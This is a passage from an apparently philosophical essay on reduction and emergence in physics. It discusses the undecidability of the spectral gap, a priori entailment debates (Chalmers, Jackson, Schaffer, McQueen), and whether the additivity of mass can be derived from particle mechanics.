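4. To prevent it from vanishing, a second layer of interactions forces the grid into a pattern of squares whose sizes are all the powers of 4. Each square carries its own copy of the record. If the computer halts, every square that is large enough adds a little energy, and the total grows with the area of the grid. If it never halts, a small correction keeps the total below zero, and the energy per particle approaches zero from below as the grid grows.
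5. The last step adds a gapless system to these records and gives every particle one extra state. When all the particles are in their extra states, the energy is exactly zero. If the computer never halts, the gapless system provides a continuous range of energies just above the ground state. If it halts, the added energy pushes that range out of the way, leaving the zero-energy state with a gap of at least 1.

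No algorithm can always determine whether such a material has a gap, because one that could would solve the halting problem. Every material in the family either has a gap of at least 1 or is gapless in the strict sense, so borderline cases are not responsible. Cubitt and colleagues changed the gapless system in step 5 to extend the result to any property that distinguishes a material from a gapped one whose particles are uncorrelated in its only ground state. *A Note on the Second Spectral Gap Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) describes this extension as "a nod to Rice's theorem", according to which no algorithm can answer any non-trivial question about what programs compute.

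### Chains, phase diagrams and magnets

Physicists had reasons to expect a single row of particles to be easier to deal with. A row cannot carry a pattern like the one in step 4, because once a tile recurs, whatever followed it the first time can repeat forever. *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2018) replaces that pattern with special markers that divide the row into segments, whose length adjusts to the time the computer takes to halt. In these chains, the gap closes if the computer halts. Some of them have a constant gap up to a length that no algorithm can compute in general, and are gapless beyond it.

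A phase diagram shows which phase a material is in as a quantity such as pressure or magnetic field varies. In earlier constructions, the undecidable cases made up a vanishingly small share of that quantity's possible values. In *Uncomputability of Phase Diagrams*, Bausch, Cubitt and Watson (2019) built a model in which undecidable cases occupy a definite share of the range, so the phase diagram as a whole is uncomputable.

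Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, had already proved a similar result for a much older model of magnets, the Ising lattice, in which each spin is either 0 or 1. They designed blocks of spins whose lowest-energy states reproduce logical operations, and joined them so that each row records one step of a cellular automaton, a row or grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Some automata can carry out any computation. An external magnetic field on the first row sets the input. Further blocks magnify the outcome, becoming all 0s or all 1s depending on the state of one cell. The average magnetisation of the infinite lattice then depends on the computation, so no algorithm can calculate it for every lattice. Gu and colleagues concluded that laws about such properties cannot be deduced from the interactions. They took this to support the physicist Philip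 Anderson, whose 1972 essay "More Is Different" argued that large systems have properties that are hard or impossible to deduce from the laws for their parts. But the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues in *More is Different…Sometimes* that Anderson's published position is consistent with reductionism.

A sample's gap can depend on what happens at its edges. In *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026) therefore defined a gap for the interior of an infinite system, as the least energy that any local change requires. Their method produces upper bounds arbitrarily close to this bulk gap, but they also proved that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the gap is greater than zero.

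The proof uses a chain in which each site is of type A or type B, and each pair of neighbours of different types adds 2 units of energy. An island of B sites in a chain of A sites has two ends, so it adds at least 4 units. If the encoded computer never halts, nothing inside the island can offset this energy, and the chain of A sites is a gapped ground state. If it halts, the inside of a long enough island has an energy below −4, so the ground state consists of B sites instead, and these have a continuous range of energies.

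Xu and colleagues applied their method for upper bounds to the kagome antiferromagnet, a well-studied model of a magnet whose atoms form triangles and hexagons. They showed that its gap is at most 0.94 times the interaction strength, but simulations still give conflicting results about whether it has a gap. *Undecidable quantum storage* (2026) extends undecidability to memory by showing that no algorithm can tell from the noise rate whether a fixed quantum circuit retains information.

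### The objection that real samples are finite

The energies of any finite sample are computable in principle, since its interactions form a finite table of numbers. The difficulty comes from asking about systems of unbounded size, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson indicates in the title of a blog post, *Ask an unbounded question, get an uncomputable answer*. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard finite systems as computable, but reply that physicists understand real materials through concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems. Their reply is part of a wider debate about infinite limits, in which *Less is Different* (Butterfield 2011) argues that emergence in such limits is compatible with reduction.

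Cubitt and colleagues answer the objection differently. Physicists usually learn about large samples by extrapolating from smaller ones, which can fail in these models. A sample may look gapless at every size anyone has studied and then acquire a gap of 1 when it grows past a threshold, and no algorithm can compute that threshold in general. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the result could never matter in practice. But the energies at each particular size still follow from the interactions, even if a statement about all sizes at once may not.

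In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap: An Epistemological Look*, Ippoliti and Caprara (2021) argue that the models are too artificial to represent any physical system, and conclude that the theorem does not undermine reductionism in a strong sense, though it leaves the question open in a weaker one. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, objects that Ippoliti and Caprara rely on the claim that an actual computer could calculate the properties of any finite system of spins. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of particles. Just 300 particles with two states each have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ joint basic states, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Tachikawa is right about actual computers, but Nagel's question was whether one statement follows from others, and that doesn't depend on how long the derivation is.

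A more serious limitation is that the models are artificial. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) shows that a tiny change removes the undecidability from the chains of Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues. In those chains, dividing the row into segments lowers the energy only by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. If each marker adds a small extra energy ε, then beyond a certain segment length this increase always exceeds the reduction. A computer that takes too long to halt then no longer affects the gap, and checking a limited number of chain lengths settles whether the chain has a gap. This works for any ε above zero. Xu and colleagues report that their chains are just as sensitive. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia do not expect such a simple change to work on the square grid, where the pattern of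 squares is more rigid, but whether the result for the grid is stable remains open.

### No general procedure and no derivation

Tachikawa distinguishes generic undecidability, where no single algorithm gives the right answer for every system in a class, from specific undecidability, where nobody can prove or disprove that one particular system has the property. Gu and colleagues move too quickly from the generic kind to a conclusion about laws in general. Generic undecidability implies that at least one lattice lacks a proof of its magnetisation, because otherwise an algorithm could find the value for every lattice by checking all possible proofs one after another. But it does not follow that most lattices lack a proof, or that any lattice physicists have studied does.

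Mathematicians can often derive answers to individual cases of a problem that no general procedure solves. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, yet mathematicians have settled the question for many equations, including the family in Fermat's Last Theorem. Individual cases of the spectral gap problem can also be derived. If the universal computer halts on n, running it long enough proves that it does, and the theorem of Cubitt and colleagues then entails that the corresponding grid is gapped. Every gapped grid in their family therefore has a derivation, and only gapless grids can lack one. In the chains of Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, halting closes the gap, so only gapped chains can lack a derivation.

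Cubitt and colleagues wrote that their methods could not pinpoint a material whose gap is unprovable, but Tachikawa describes how to specify one using Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. By this theorem, ZFC, the set of axioms most mathematicians work within, cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A program can be written to search through all the proofs in ZFC and halt only if it finds a contradiction. Encoding this program in a grid gives a material that is gapless if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC could prove that the material is gapless, it could prove its own consistency.

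Such a material is the closest that physics has come to a whole whose properties do not follow from a theory of its parts. Even so, two infinite grids with the same interactions cannot differ in whether they are gapless, so the parts and their arrangement still fix the property. The physical theory describes every interaction exactly, and the missing premise is mathematical. In Nagel's terms, the property is emergent relative to quantum mechanics plus ZFC, but not if we add the axiom that ZFC is consistent. The larger system cannot prove its own consistency either, so a program that looks for contradictions in it gives another material of the same kind.

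A property of a particular material can be unprovable even when an algorithm exists that would give the right answer. Shiraishi (2026), in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable*, studied frustration-free grids, in which a single state gives every interaction its lowest possible energy. For particles with a given number of basic states, the condition that a grid of some size is frustration-free amounts to a set of polynomial equations. By a theorem of David Hilbert, finitely many of the equations for all sizes imply the rest. So testing a grid of one particular size, the same for all interactions between such particles, settles the question for every size.

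Yet Shiraishi also constructed a grid that is frustration-free if and only if ZFC is consistent, so ZFC cannot prove that the grid is frustration-free. The two results are compatible because no algorithm can compute the required size for every number of basic states. ZFC proves that a sufficient size exists for the particles in Shiraishi's grid, but it cannot prove that any particular size is large enough. A physicist with unlimited computing power could test the grid at a sufficient size and get the right answer, but could not prove within ZFC that the test had settled the question.

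## Whether facts about parts entail facts about wholes a priori

Nobody can prove within ZFC that Shiraishi's grid is frustration-free, but some philosophers use a wider notion of entailment that does not depend on a list of axioms. A statement P *a priori entails* Q if someone could know that "if P then Q" is true without further empirical evidence. If mathematicians can know by reflection that ZFC is consistent, then the facts about the grid's interactions a priori entail that it is frustration-free.

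According to the *a priori entailment theory*, a reductive explanation succeeds if and only if the more basic facts a priori entail the fact to be explained. David Chalmers defends a version of this theory in *Constructing the World* (2012). Scientists don't have to spell out the whole entailment. In a passage McQueen quotes, Chalmers writes that they usually give just enough detail to make it plausible that someone could fill in the rest.

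### Entailment without definitions

The core deducibility theory allows definitions as extra premises, but few ordinary words have exact definitions. In *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, Chalmers and Jackson (2001) argue that a priori entailment does not require exact definitions. They use an example from the debate about knowledge that Edmund Gettier started. Smith has good reason to believe that Jones owns a Ford, so he infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although he has no idea where Brown is. Jones does not own a Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, yet most people agree that it is not knowledge. They can tell this from the story alone, even though philosophers had failed to agree on a definition of knowledge after four decades of trying.

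Chalmers and Jackson think that someone with the concept of water could similarly work out where the water is from a description of the world that never mentions water. The description would have to include:

- all the truths of a completed microphysics, including its laws
- a statement that there is nothing else, to exclude such things as angels
- a "you are here" marker, because a map does not tell its readers where they are
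- all the truths about what conscious experiences are like, because people apply words such as "red" and "hot" partly by how things look and feel

Chalmers and Jackson add the truths about experience to the physical truths so that their argument about water does not depend on whether physics entails truths about experience. They first argue that the positions, velocities and masses of particles imply the shapes, motions and composition of larger systems, which they regard as only a change of scale. They then argue that these facts, together with how the systems look and feel, imply which systems are water. No human could take in so much information, so they imagine someone exploring it with a supercomputer and a virtual-reality device.

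If Chalmers and Jackson are right, some of Nagel's bridge principles are conclusions rather than extra premises. For example, they find it plausible that anyone who has the concept of heat can infer "molecular motion is heat" from "molecular motion is the dominant cause of our heat sensations". This is compatible with Nagel's point that people who say their milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules, because the inference does not require defining heat in molecular terms.

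Defenders of the a priori entailment theory prefer it to Nagel's because his seems to count some forms of dualism as reductions. Some dualists hold that conscious experience is not physical but depends on the brain through extra laws of nature. If those laws count as bridge principles, truths about experience follow from truths about the brain, and dualism satisfies Nagel's formal conditions for reducing consciousness to physics. Nagel also required a worthwhile reduction to connect laws that had seemed unrelated, but a sufficiently systematic set of dualist laws might do that too. The a priori entailment theory excludes such laws because nobody could know them by reasoning alone.

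### Boiling water and collections of particles

Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker had argued in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999) that microphysics does not a priori entail even ordinary truths about water or life. They did not think this prevents scientists from explaining water and life reductively, and they concluded that a missing a priori entailment is no evidence against a physical explanation of consciousness either. Chalmers and Jackson reply to several of their arguments:

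- *Definitions.* Block and Stalnaker argue that no definition of "water" or "life" would support the entailment. But the same is true of "knowledge", and people can still judge Smith's case.
- *Twin Earth.* On an imaginary planet, a different substance, XYZ, looks and behaves like water, and "boiling" refers to what XYZ does when heated. Its inhabitants could not deduce from physics that H₂O would boil, because in their sense of the word it can't. Chalmers and Jackson answer that this concerns what the inhabitants would say about a situation they know is not their own. The entailment concerns what people could conclude if they learned that a description was true of their own surroundings.
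- *Ignorance of molecules.* Someone who has never heard of molecules could not tell from a physical theory and a description of boiling H₂O that water was boiling, since the description might not apply to the stuff nearby. The "you are here" marker supplies this missing information.

Block and Stalnaker also imagine a world with the same microphysics as ours in which a non-physical "ghost heat" does everything molecular motion does, so there are two kinds of heat. The statement that nothing else exists rules this out. Each of these examples leaves out part of the description that Chalmers and Jackson require, so none refutes them. But Chalmers and Jackson's replies do not establish the entailment either, and nobody can carry out the reasoning to test it.

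In *Blocking the A Priori Passage*, Elpidorou doubts that having a concept is enough to let someone apply it from a microphysical description. People who understand the word "water" can identify water from a description of something clear and drinkable that fills the rivers, but it doesn't follow that they could identify it from a list of particle positions. The story about Smith never uses the word "knowledge", but it describes beliefs and reasons, not particles. Elpidorou argues that a reasoner needs principles connecting particles to water to get from one to the other. If those principles are already part of understanding the word "water", or part of the microphysics, the entailment holds only because the premises already include the answer.

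In one of Elpidorou's examples, the rule that a system's mass is the sum of its parts' masses is useful only to someone who already knows which particles make up the system. Elpidorou compares the particles to the pixels of a picture, from which a viewer cannot tell what the picture shows. This seems too pessimistic about mass, because one can ask for the mass of any chosen set of particles, as physicists do for two photons flying apart, without first deciding whether they form an object. Elpidorou's objection is stronger for words such as "water" and "tiger", where the reasoner has to recognise a kind of thing. Chalmers and Jackson would say that an ideal reasoner could do this, but they support that claim mainly with cases described in more familiar terms.

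### Whether additivity is knowable a priori

Several philosophers have treated the additivity of mass as an easy example of an a priori connection. In 1994 Scott Sturgeon wrote that once we find that a 15-stone object consists of three 5-stone parts, we no longer wonder about its weight. In 2011 Esa Diaz-Leon suggested that we can perhaps infer the mass of a large object a priori from the masses of its particles, because we use the same word, "mass", for both.

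McQueen says that Diaz-Leon, as well as Chalmers and Jackson, wrongly treat additivity as an a priori truth. This charge is unfair to all three. McQueen leaves out the "maybe" at the start of the sentence he quotes from Diaz-Leon. Chalmers and Jackson only ask whether additivity is a priori, and say that anyone worried about it can include the relevant principles in the microphysics.

Relativity shows that the inference Diaz-Leon suggested is invalid. The mass of a pair of photons depends on the angle between them, so nobody can infer it from the photons' masses alone. Nor can anyone work out how masses combine from the fact that the word "mass" applies to both the photons and the pair. When physicists weighed the deuteron, they concluded that masses do not add. If "mass" had until then meant something additive by definition, they should have concluded instead that nothing has mass in that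 sense.

Even if this refutation shows that "masses add" is not knowable a priori, the conditional "if Newton's laws hold, masses add" might be, and experiments that show Newton's laws to be false do not count against it. McQueen's derivation is meant to establish this conditional. McQueen takes physicists' partial derivation as a sign that a complete one exists, and therefore thinks the case supports the a priori entailment theory. But the complete derivation needs the premise that a composite's mass stays constant however its parts move. The entailment is a priori only if this premise is part of understanding the word "mass" as it applies to composites.

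Chalmers and Jackson propose including the rule in the microphysics, which avoids this difficulty. But the rule is then a premise, as Broad thought a law of composition had to be, and the example no longer shows that facts about particles alone entail facts about wholes. This does not matter to Chalmers and Jackson. They say the base could even include every physical fact about large objects, because their dispute with Block and Stalnaker about consciousness would remain.

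### The parody argument

Chalmers used the theory in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) to argue that no physical theory can reductively explain consciousness. McQueen sets out this argument and constructs a parallel one about non-additive mass. In the table, "physics" stands for a complete microphysical description of the world plus the statement that there is nothing else fundamental:

| Step | Consciousness | Non-additive mass |
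|---|---|---|
| First premise | It is conceivable that physics is true and nothing is conscious. | It is conceivable that physics is true and nothing has non-additive mass. |
| Second premise | If that is conceivable, physics does not a priori entail that something is conscious. | If that is conceivable, physics does not a priori entail that something has non-additive mass. |
| Third premise | Without such an entailment, consciousness is not reducible to physics. | Without such an entailment, non-additive mass is not reducible to physics. |
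| Conclusion | Consciousness is not reducible to physics. | Non-additive mass is not reducible to physics. |

The first premise of the argument about mass would appeal to anyone who thinks that additivity is a priori. They find non-additive mass inconceivable, so any world they can conceive of, including one with our physics, lacks it. The second premise is true by definition in both arguments, since "conceivable" here means "not ruled out a priori". The third premise is the a priori entailment theory. Yet if the physics is special relativity, the conclusion about mass is false, because physicists can derive the mass of a pair of photons from their energies and momenta. McQueen therefore rejects the first premise.

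McQueen again uses Lewis's idea of naturalness to explain the mistake. Before relativity, someone might have been sure that "mass" could apply only to something additive. But in relativity the most natural property the word could refer to is rest mass, so knowing the physics overrides the earlier intuition. Chalmers relies on a similar intuition that "consciousness" cannot apply to anything describable purely in terms of structure and function. Since physics is incomplete, McQueen argues, further discoveries might override that intuition too.

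McQueen claims only that the argument about consciousness is inconclusive, not that it has a false premise or a false conclusion. To complete it, Chalmers would need to add the premise that the details of fundamental physics are unlikely to change our view of what "consciousness" most naturally refers to. McQueen thinks this premise would be hard to justify.

A defender of Chalmers could argue that the discovery about mass was a surprise of a limited kind. Physicists already thought of mass as a body's resistance to acceleration, and relativity changed the rule for calculating it. Chalmers holds that however such details turn out, physics describes only structure and change, and that from structure and change one can deduce only more structure and change. If he is right, new details of the same general kind would not let us deduce anything else.

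Second, "mass" refers to whatever best fills a role in the laws of motion, so learning the laws can change our view of what fills it. If we identify pain by how it feels rather than what it does, the laws have less influence over what "pain" refers to. McQueen could answer that this is another intuition formed without knowing the whole of physics. But that answer is weaker than the parody makes it seem, because the example of mass shows only that an intuition about a role can mislead us. Even so, the parody is a good warning against assuming that whatever seems conceivable cannot be ruled out a priori.

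### Schaffer's gaps

McQueen and Chalmers agree that physics a priori entails ordinary facts about composites. Schaffer (2017) denies this in *The Ground Between the Gaps*, arguing that there are two explanatory gaps between a water molecule and the two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom that form it. People often say that there is no gap in this case, but that there is one between the brain and experience. Schaffer argues that both cases have gaps.

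The first gap concerns whether wholes exist. *Mereological nihilists* hold that particles never compose anything, so there are atoms bonded in the pattern of a water molecule but no molecule in addition to them. Schaffer considers this view consistent, and no observation could refute it, since a world without composites would look exactly like ours.

The second gap is about what the composite is like. To calculate the molecule's mass, Schaffer starts with atomic masses of 1, 1 and 16. Deriving 18 from them also requires an equation that adds the masses. If they multiplied, the answer would be 16. Schaffer calls such an equation a principle of property inheritance. A non-additive rule would also be an inheritance principle, so this gap exists whether or not a property is additive.

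In Schaffer's view, a molecule's atoms *ground* it, which means that it exists and has its properties because of them. General principles of grounding link the atoms to the molecule, much as laws of nature link causes to effects. Given these principles, the atoms and their bonds determine what the molecule is like, but nobody can know the principles by reasoning alone.

### A world of massless wholes

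To show that even the simplest inheritance principle could be false, Schaffer describes *zeroism*, the view that composites exist but do nothing and have no mass, acceleration or location. Schaffer does not find zeroism attractive, but thinks it involves no contradiction. It is even compatible with Newton's second law, since composites satisfy the law trivially, with zero on both sides of the equation, and the particles move exactly as they do in ordinary mechanics.

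In a note, Schaffer says that every derivation of additive mass, including McQueen's, makes an assumption a zeroist would reject about what composites inherit. For example, Kibble and Berkshire assume that when two bound particles accelerate together, the body they compose accelerates with them. McQueen's derivation also requires the pair itself to exert a force on the remaining particle, but a zeroist would say that only its two particles do. Newton seems to have seen the need for such principles, since he stated in the *Principia* that the motion of a whole is the sum of the motions of its parts.

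Zeroists still have to say what they mean by "composite" and "mass". When the 3-kilogram and 4-kilogram particles are bound together, they accelerate at 1 m/s² while the standard kilogram accelerates at 7 m/s² in the opposite direction. Zeroists accept these accelerations. If "the mass of the pair" means how strongly the two particles together resist acceleration, it is 7 kilograms and zeroism is false. So zeroism has to be a claim about a further single object, distinct from the two particles.

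It is doubtful that such an object could be nowhere. If a wall consists of certain bricks, it is surely where the bricks are, and this seems to be part of what "consists of" means. A zeroist could concede this and say that the composite moves with its parts but has no mass. Newton's second law would still hold, since a force of zero equals a mass of zero times any acceleration. But the composite would then accelerate at 1 m/s² with its parts, and Kibble and Berkshire's definition of mass as a ratio of accelerations would give it a mass of 7 kilograms. So anyone who accepts that definition and holds that composites are where their parts are cannot consistently be a zeroist, at least about bodies whose parts move together.

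Schaffer would probably reply that these are substantive principles and not matters of meaning. He holds that analysing a concept can tell us only what a thing must be like to fall under it, not whether any such thing exists. But "a thing composed of bricks must be where the bricks are" states what a thing must be like to fall under the concept of being composed of bricks. If this condition is correct, a massless object that is nowhere cannot be a composite, even one with a surprising nature.

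Whether composites exist would remain an open question, but it does not undermine the additivity of mass. If there are no composites, it is trivially true that every composite's mass is the sum of its parts' masses. A nihilist can also accept everything Perry says about effective mass, since that depends only on how the particles move.

### Replies to Schaffer

Most of the published replies to Schaffer defend the special status of consciousness, but they also bear on mass. Rabin (2019), in *Grounding the Gaps or Bumping the Rug?*, grants that we may be unable to know a priori whether particles compose a koala. But someone who knew the position of every particle could work out that some of them are arranged "koala-wise", meaning that they would form a koala if they formed anything. Rabin finds no similar entailment for consciousness, so it still has a special gap. For mass, one can similarly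 deduce from the laws for particles that the 3-kilogram and 4-kilogram particles, bound together, behave as a 7-kilogram particle would, whether or not they compose anything.

Rabin also complains that Schaffer's principles of grounding are too easy to come by. Someone could claim that the only fundamental thing is a single peanut, and add principles that link each state of the peanut to a state of every koala. Facts about koalas would then follow from facts about the peanut, just as the density of water follows from a theory of atoms once a chemist has added that density to the theory. Schaffer suggests that the right principles may be those of the simplest and strongest overall system, as with laws of nature. This test would exclude the peanut principles, but it goes beyond logic, as does Nagel's demand that a reduction should connect unrelated laws.

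Rabin also objects that if dualists renamed their laws connecting brain and experience "principles of grounding", Schaffer would have to count their view as physicalism. This repeats the complaint against Nagel's bridge principles. Schaffer answers that such principles are links, not extra ingredients of the world, just as a rule of inference is not an extra premise. This may settle what to call the view, but someone still needs to know the rule to get from 1, 1 and 16 to 18, whether it is a premise or a link.

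In *No Ground to Bridge the Gap*, Sassarini separates two questions that Schaffer treats together. One is whether molecules belong on a complete list of what exists. The other is whether we understand how atoms give rise to what people ordinarily call molecules, and we do, because chemistry explains how atoms bond. Sassarini largely sets aside Schaffer's gap about the nature of composites, where zeroism belongs, but the distinction applies there too. A grocer who says that a bag of sugar has a mass of 1 kilogram is correct in the ordinary sense, whatever philosophers conclude about composites.

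Sassarini also criticises an example in which Schaffer treats pain like mass. Three nerve fibres fire with intensities of 1, 1 and 5, and under a principle of grounding these add up to a pain of 7 on a scale of 15. Sassarini objects that a dualist could accept the same equation as a law based on observed correlations, and that the equation does not explain why the firing hurts at all. With mass, by contrast, the laws of motion explain why the sum of the particles' masses, rather than some other combination of them, determines how the particles move together.

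In *Lightweight and Heavyweight Anti-Physicalism*, Aleksiev suggests that the two sides conceive of composites differently. Schaffer thinks of a molecule as something over and above its atoms, so knowing that the molecule exists requires information beyond the facts about the atoms. Chalmers thinks of it as nothing over and above them, just as a party is nothing more than people dancing and drinking. Once we know about the people, there is nothing more to learn about the party. Aleksiev admits that "over and above" is a rough phrase and does not say which side is right. But his suggestion explains why zeroism seems coherent to some philosophers and absurd to others. It seems absurd if a composite is nothing over and above its parts, because then there is no further object that could lack their mass.

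Schaffer anticipated this kind of answer. He argued that if the meanings of words are enough to derive a molecule from its atoms, they should also be enough to derive a feeling from neurons. Aleksiev replies that this assumes a feeling is nothing over and above neurons, which opponents of physicalism deny. Aleksiev also argues that even on Schaffer's picture, some gaps are deeper than others. Reflecting on what a pain is like reveals nothing about its supposed physical basis, so the gap between them still needs a special explanation.

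Schaffer and Chalmers are closer on what a derivation requires than their dispute suggests. In *Constructing the World*, Chalmers accepts that if composites are further objects, the base may have to include general principles about when particles compose something. Schaffer quotes this with approval and says that they disagree only about how plausible it is that composites are further objects.

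## Must a reductive explanation be a derivation?

Chalmers and Schaffer disagree about which premises we need before facts about composites follow from facts about particles. Some philosophers deny that a reductive explanation has to be a derivation at all. The additivity of mass in Newtonian mechanics gives them a simple argument:

1. The textbook account explains why masses add.
2. That account is not a full derivation of the rule from the laws for particles.
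3. According to the deducibility view, a successful reductive explanation has to be such a derivation.
4. So the deducibility view is false.

This argument draws on McQueen's list of the gaps in Kibble and Berkshire's half page, but McQueen does not accept its conclusion. A defender of derivation can reject any of the three premises.

### Replies to the argument

Someone who rejects the first premise says that the textbook account is incomplete. Kibble and Berkshire derive the mass of two particles that accelerate together, but their half-page derivation does not explain why the mass of a wobbling jelly is also the sum of the masses of its parts. On this reply, the account explains exactly what it derives, so the case supports the deducibility view.

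If a reductive explanation must be an exact derivation, complete explanations are rare. Nagel thought that few derivations in modern mathematical physics avoid approximations. *Emergence: from physics to biology, sociology, and computer science* (2025) reports a stronger claim by the chemist Hans Primas, that science has no example of theory reduction that is both nontrivial and "physically well-founded". If Primas is right, requiring exact derivation implies that physicists have never explained one theory by another, except in trivial cases.

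The second premise is ambiguous. The core deducibility theory requires only that the conclusion be deducible, even if no one has written the deduction down. The argument therefore needs the claim that no full derivation exists, but the textbook shows only that two physicists left something out. McQueen offers his own derivation to fill the gap, but it succeeds only if a composite's mass stays constant however its parts move, which is a premise about wholes.

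The remaining option is to reject the third premise and adopt a weaker standard. Schaffner accepts partial reductions, which he calls "largely completed reductions containing exceptions or failures of attempted reductions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). One of his examples is the reduction of optics to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which succeeds almost everywhere. Mass fits this standard poorly, because the textbook derivation covers only bodies whose parts all have the same acceleration, and nearly every real body would be an exception.

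Chalmers's standard fits better because he asks only for enough detail to make it plausible that someone could complete the entailment, but derivation is still the test. McQueen adds that if nobody could extend the textbook argument to more complex bodies, we should arguably deny that the additivity of mass is reducible to the laws for particles.

### McQueen's dilemma

The generalised Nagel-Schaffner model also sets a weaker standard, because it asks only for a close analogue of the law. McQueen argues that the physicists' explanations of additive mass fail even this test, whichever one we choose:

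- Kibble and Berkshire derive their result from the laws for particles, but it covers only bodies whose parts accelerate together. It uses the same concepts as the general rule, as the model requires, but it is not at least as accurate across the same range of cases.
- Feather's result covers every body, because the total force always equals the sum of the masses times the acceleration of the centre of mass. It is close enough to the general rule, but he did not derive the claim that a body's acceleration is that of its centre of mass.

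McQueen supports the first half of the dilemma with a comparison to special relativity, where physicists can also derive that masses add when all the parts have the same velocity. Nobody concludes from this that relativity explains why masses add in general, because in relativity they generally don't. A derivation for a special case is therefore no evidence that the rule holds in other cases, even approximately.

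This is awkward for the model's defenders because the model should handle this case well. In *Reduction*, Hüttemann and Love argue that the model applies only to theories that cover largely the same things and that scientists accept at the same time. The mechanics of particles and the mechanics of everyday bodies meet both conditions.

It may be possible to avoid both halves of the dilemma. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield (2011) denies that followers of Nagel need a general account of how close an analogue must be. He says we need only be able to deduce, in a given case, that the law is approximately true and calculate how good the approximation is. Neither he nor McQueen applies this idea to jellies and gases, but one can do so without choosing a special point to represent the body.

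Take any number of particles whose masses add up to 7 kilograms and which always stay within 0.1 metres of one another. Their total momentum is zero at first. An outside force of 7 newtons then acts on them in a fixed direction for 10 seconds.

1. The forces between the particles cancel, so the sum of each particle's mass times its acceleration is always 7 newtons. Over 10 seconds, the sum of each particle's mass times the distance it travels in the direction of the force is therefore ½ × 7 × 10² = 350 kilogram metres.
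2. Two particles are at most 0.1 metres apart at the start and at most 0.1 metres apart at the end, so the distances they travel differ by at most 0.2 metres.
3. Choose any particle and call the distance it travels D. If every particle travelled exactly that far, the sum in step 1 would be 7D. The actual sum differs from 7D by at most 7 × 0.2 = 1.4, so D is between 49.8 and 50.2 metres.
4. A single particle of mass M, starting at rest, would travel 350/M metres under the same force. Whichever part we use to track the body, its mass therefore comes out between 6.97 and 7.03 kilograms.

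If the force acts for 100 seconds, the possible error falls to about 0.004%. The argument works for a jelly, a sealed canister of gas or a spinning rod. It fails for the fragments of an explosion, but they are hardly a single body with a motion of its own. The result is both derived and general, a combination McQueen's dilemma seemed to rule out. The argument assumes that a body is located somewhere among its parts and that its mass is whatever its response to a force reveals. Zeroists would reject this, but it does not state how masses combine.

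*From Grounding to Stabilisation* (2026) proposes a standard of this kind for reduction in general. Scientists achieve a reduction when they can derive the stable features of the higher level from the dynamics of the lower level, with definite limits on the error. The paper calls a higher-level description emergent if those features stay stable under a wide range of lower-level changes and support interventions that are hard to describe at the lower level. The mass of a gas canister meets the standard for reduction, and it also has the stability that the paper associates with emergence, since it hardly depends on how the molecules move.

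### A composition law as a premise

Adding a composition law to the premises is a quicker way out of the dilemma. If the law is that masses add, the general rule follows in one line, but the derivation explains nothing because it starts from what it was supposed to explain. Feather's result follows from a less obvious choice, the rule that a body moves as its centre of mass does. But the centre of mass is the only weighted average that gives a body a constant mass, and that mass is the sum of its parts' masses, so the premise contains most of the conclusion.

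A composition law can explain more if it applies to many properties and many kinds of whole. Hüttemann and Love describe a pattern of explanation, based on Broad's ideas, whose premises include general laws of composition, laws for the separate parts, and laws for their interactions. They report that the specific heat of crystals and the electrical conductivity of metals can be explained this way.

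Butterfield identifies two very general facts about composites that physicists rely on. One is that the same rule always gives the possible states of a whole from the possible states of its parts. In classical mechanics, three numbers for position and three for velocity describe a particle's state, so twelve numbers describe a pair, and there is never a thirteenth that belongs only to the pair. Quantum theory has a different rule, which allows entangled states, but it is just as uniform. The other fact is that no known fundamental force appears only when enough particles come together or form a certain arrangement. Butterfield counts both facts among the successes of reduction as deduction, but he also calls them contingent and "pieces of amazing good fortune".

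If we allow general rules about how parts combine as premises, we concede Broad's point that laws about the parts in isolation are never enough. We don't concede that anything is emergent in his sense, because these rules are not peculiar to any one whole. We can also keep the core deducibility theory, since it doesn't restrict what the explaining statements may be about. But we have to give up the idea that the parts alone explain the whole.

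*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) argues that linking premises are a deeper problem for followers of Nagel. A bridge law cannot belong to either the higher-level or the lower-level theory, because neither can account for it without the other. But if it belongs to neither, the reduction contains a premise that nothing explains. The paper concludes that neither Schaffner nor Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues solved this problem.

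The argument shows that some premises lack an explanation, which is true of every derivation. The argument would be more damaging if each reduction needed a new unexplained link. For mass, the main composition rules are that forces add and that they act in pairs, and both rules are already part of particle mechanics.

### Nagel's unproblematic example

Nagel's first example of a homogeneous reduction was the extension of mechanics from point masses to rigid bodies. He wrote that if experimenters have already established laws for rigid bodies, the extension reduces those laws to the theory.

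One such law is that a rigid body accelerates at a rate equal to the force on it divided by its mass. To derive this from Newton's second law for particles, which has the same form, a physicist has to show that the body's mass, as measured by pushing it, is the sum of the masses of its particles. Without that step, the two laws would be similar, but the quantities they call "mass" would be unrelated. Nagel's supposedly unproblematic example therefore depends on the additivity of mass. The textbook derivation of additivity does not cover rotating bodies, which Nagel's example includes.

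Nagel's claim that such cases raise no puzzles is largely right. He was concerned with reductions that mislead people about what is real, and nobody concludes from mechanics that a brick's mass is an illusion. He was also right that these reductions create no *special* logical puzzles, because the same issue arises in his main example of the other kind of reduction. The derivation of the gas law adds up the forces that all the molecules exert on a wall, so it too depends on a composition law that Nagel did not list among the premises.

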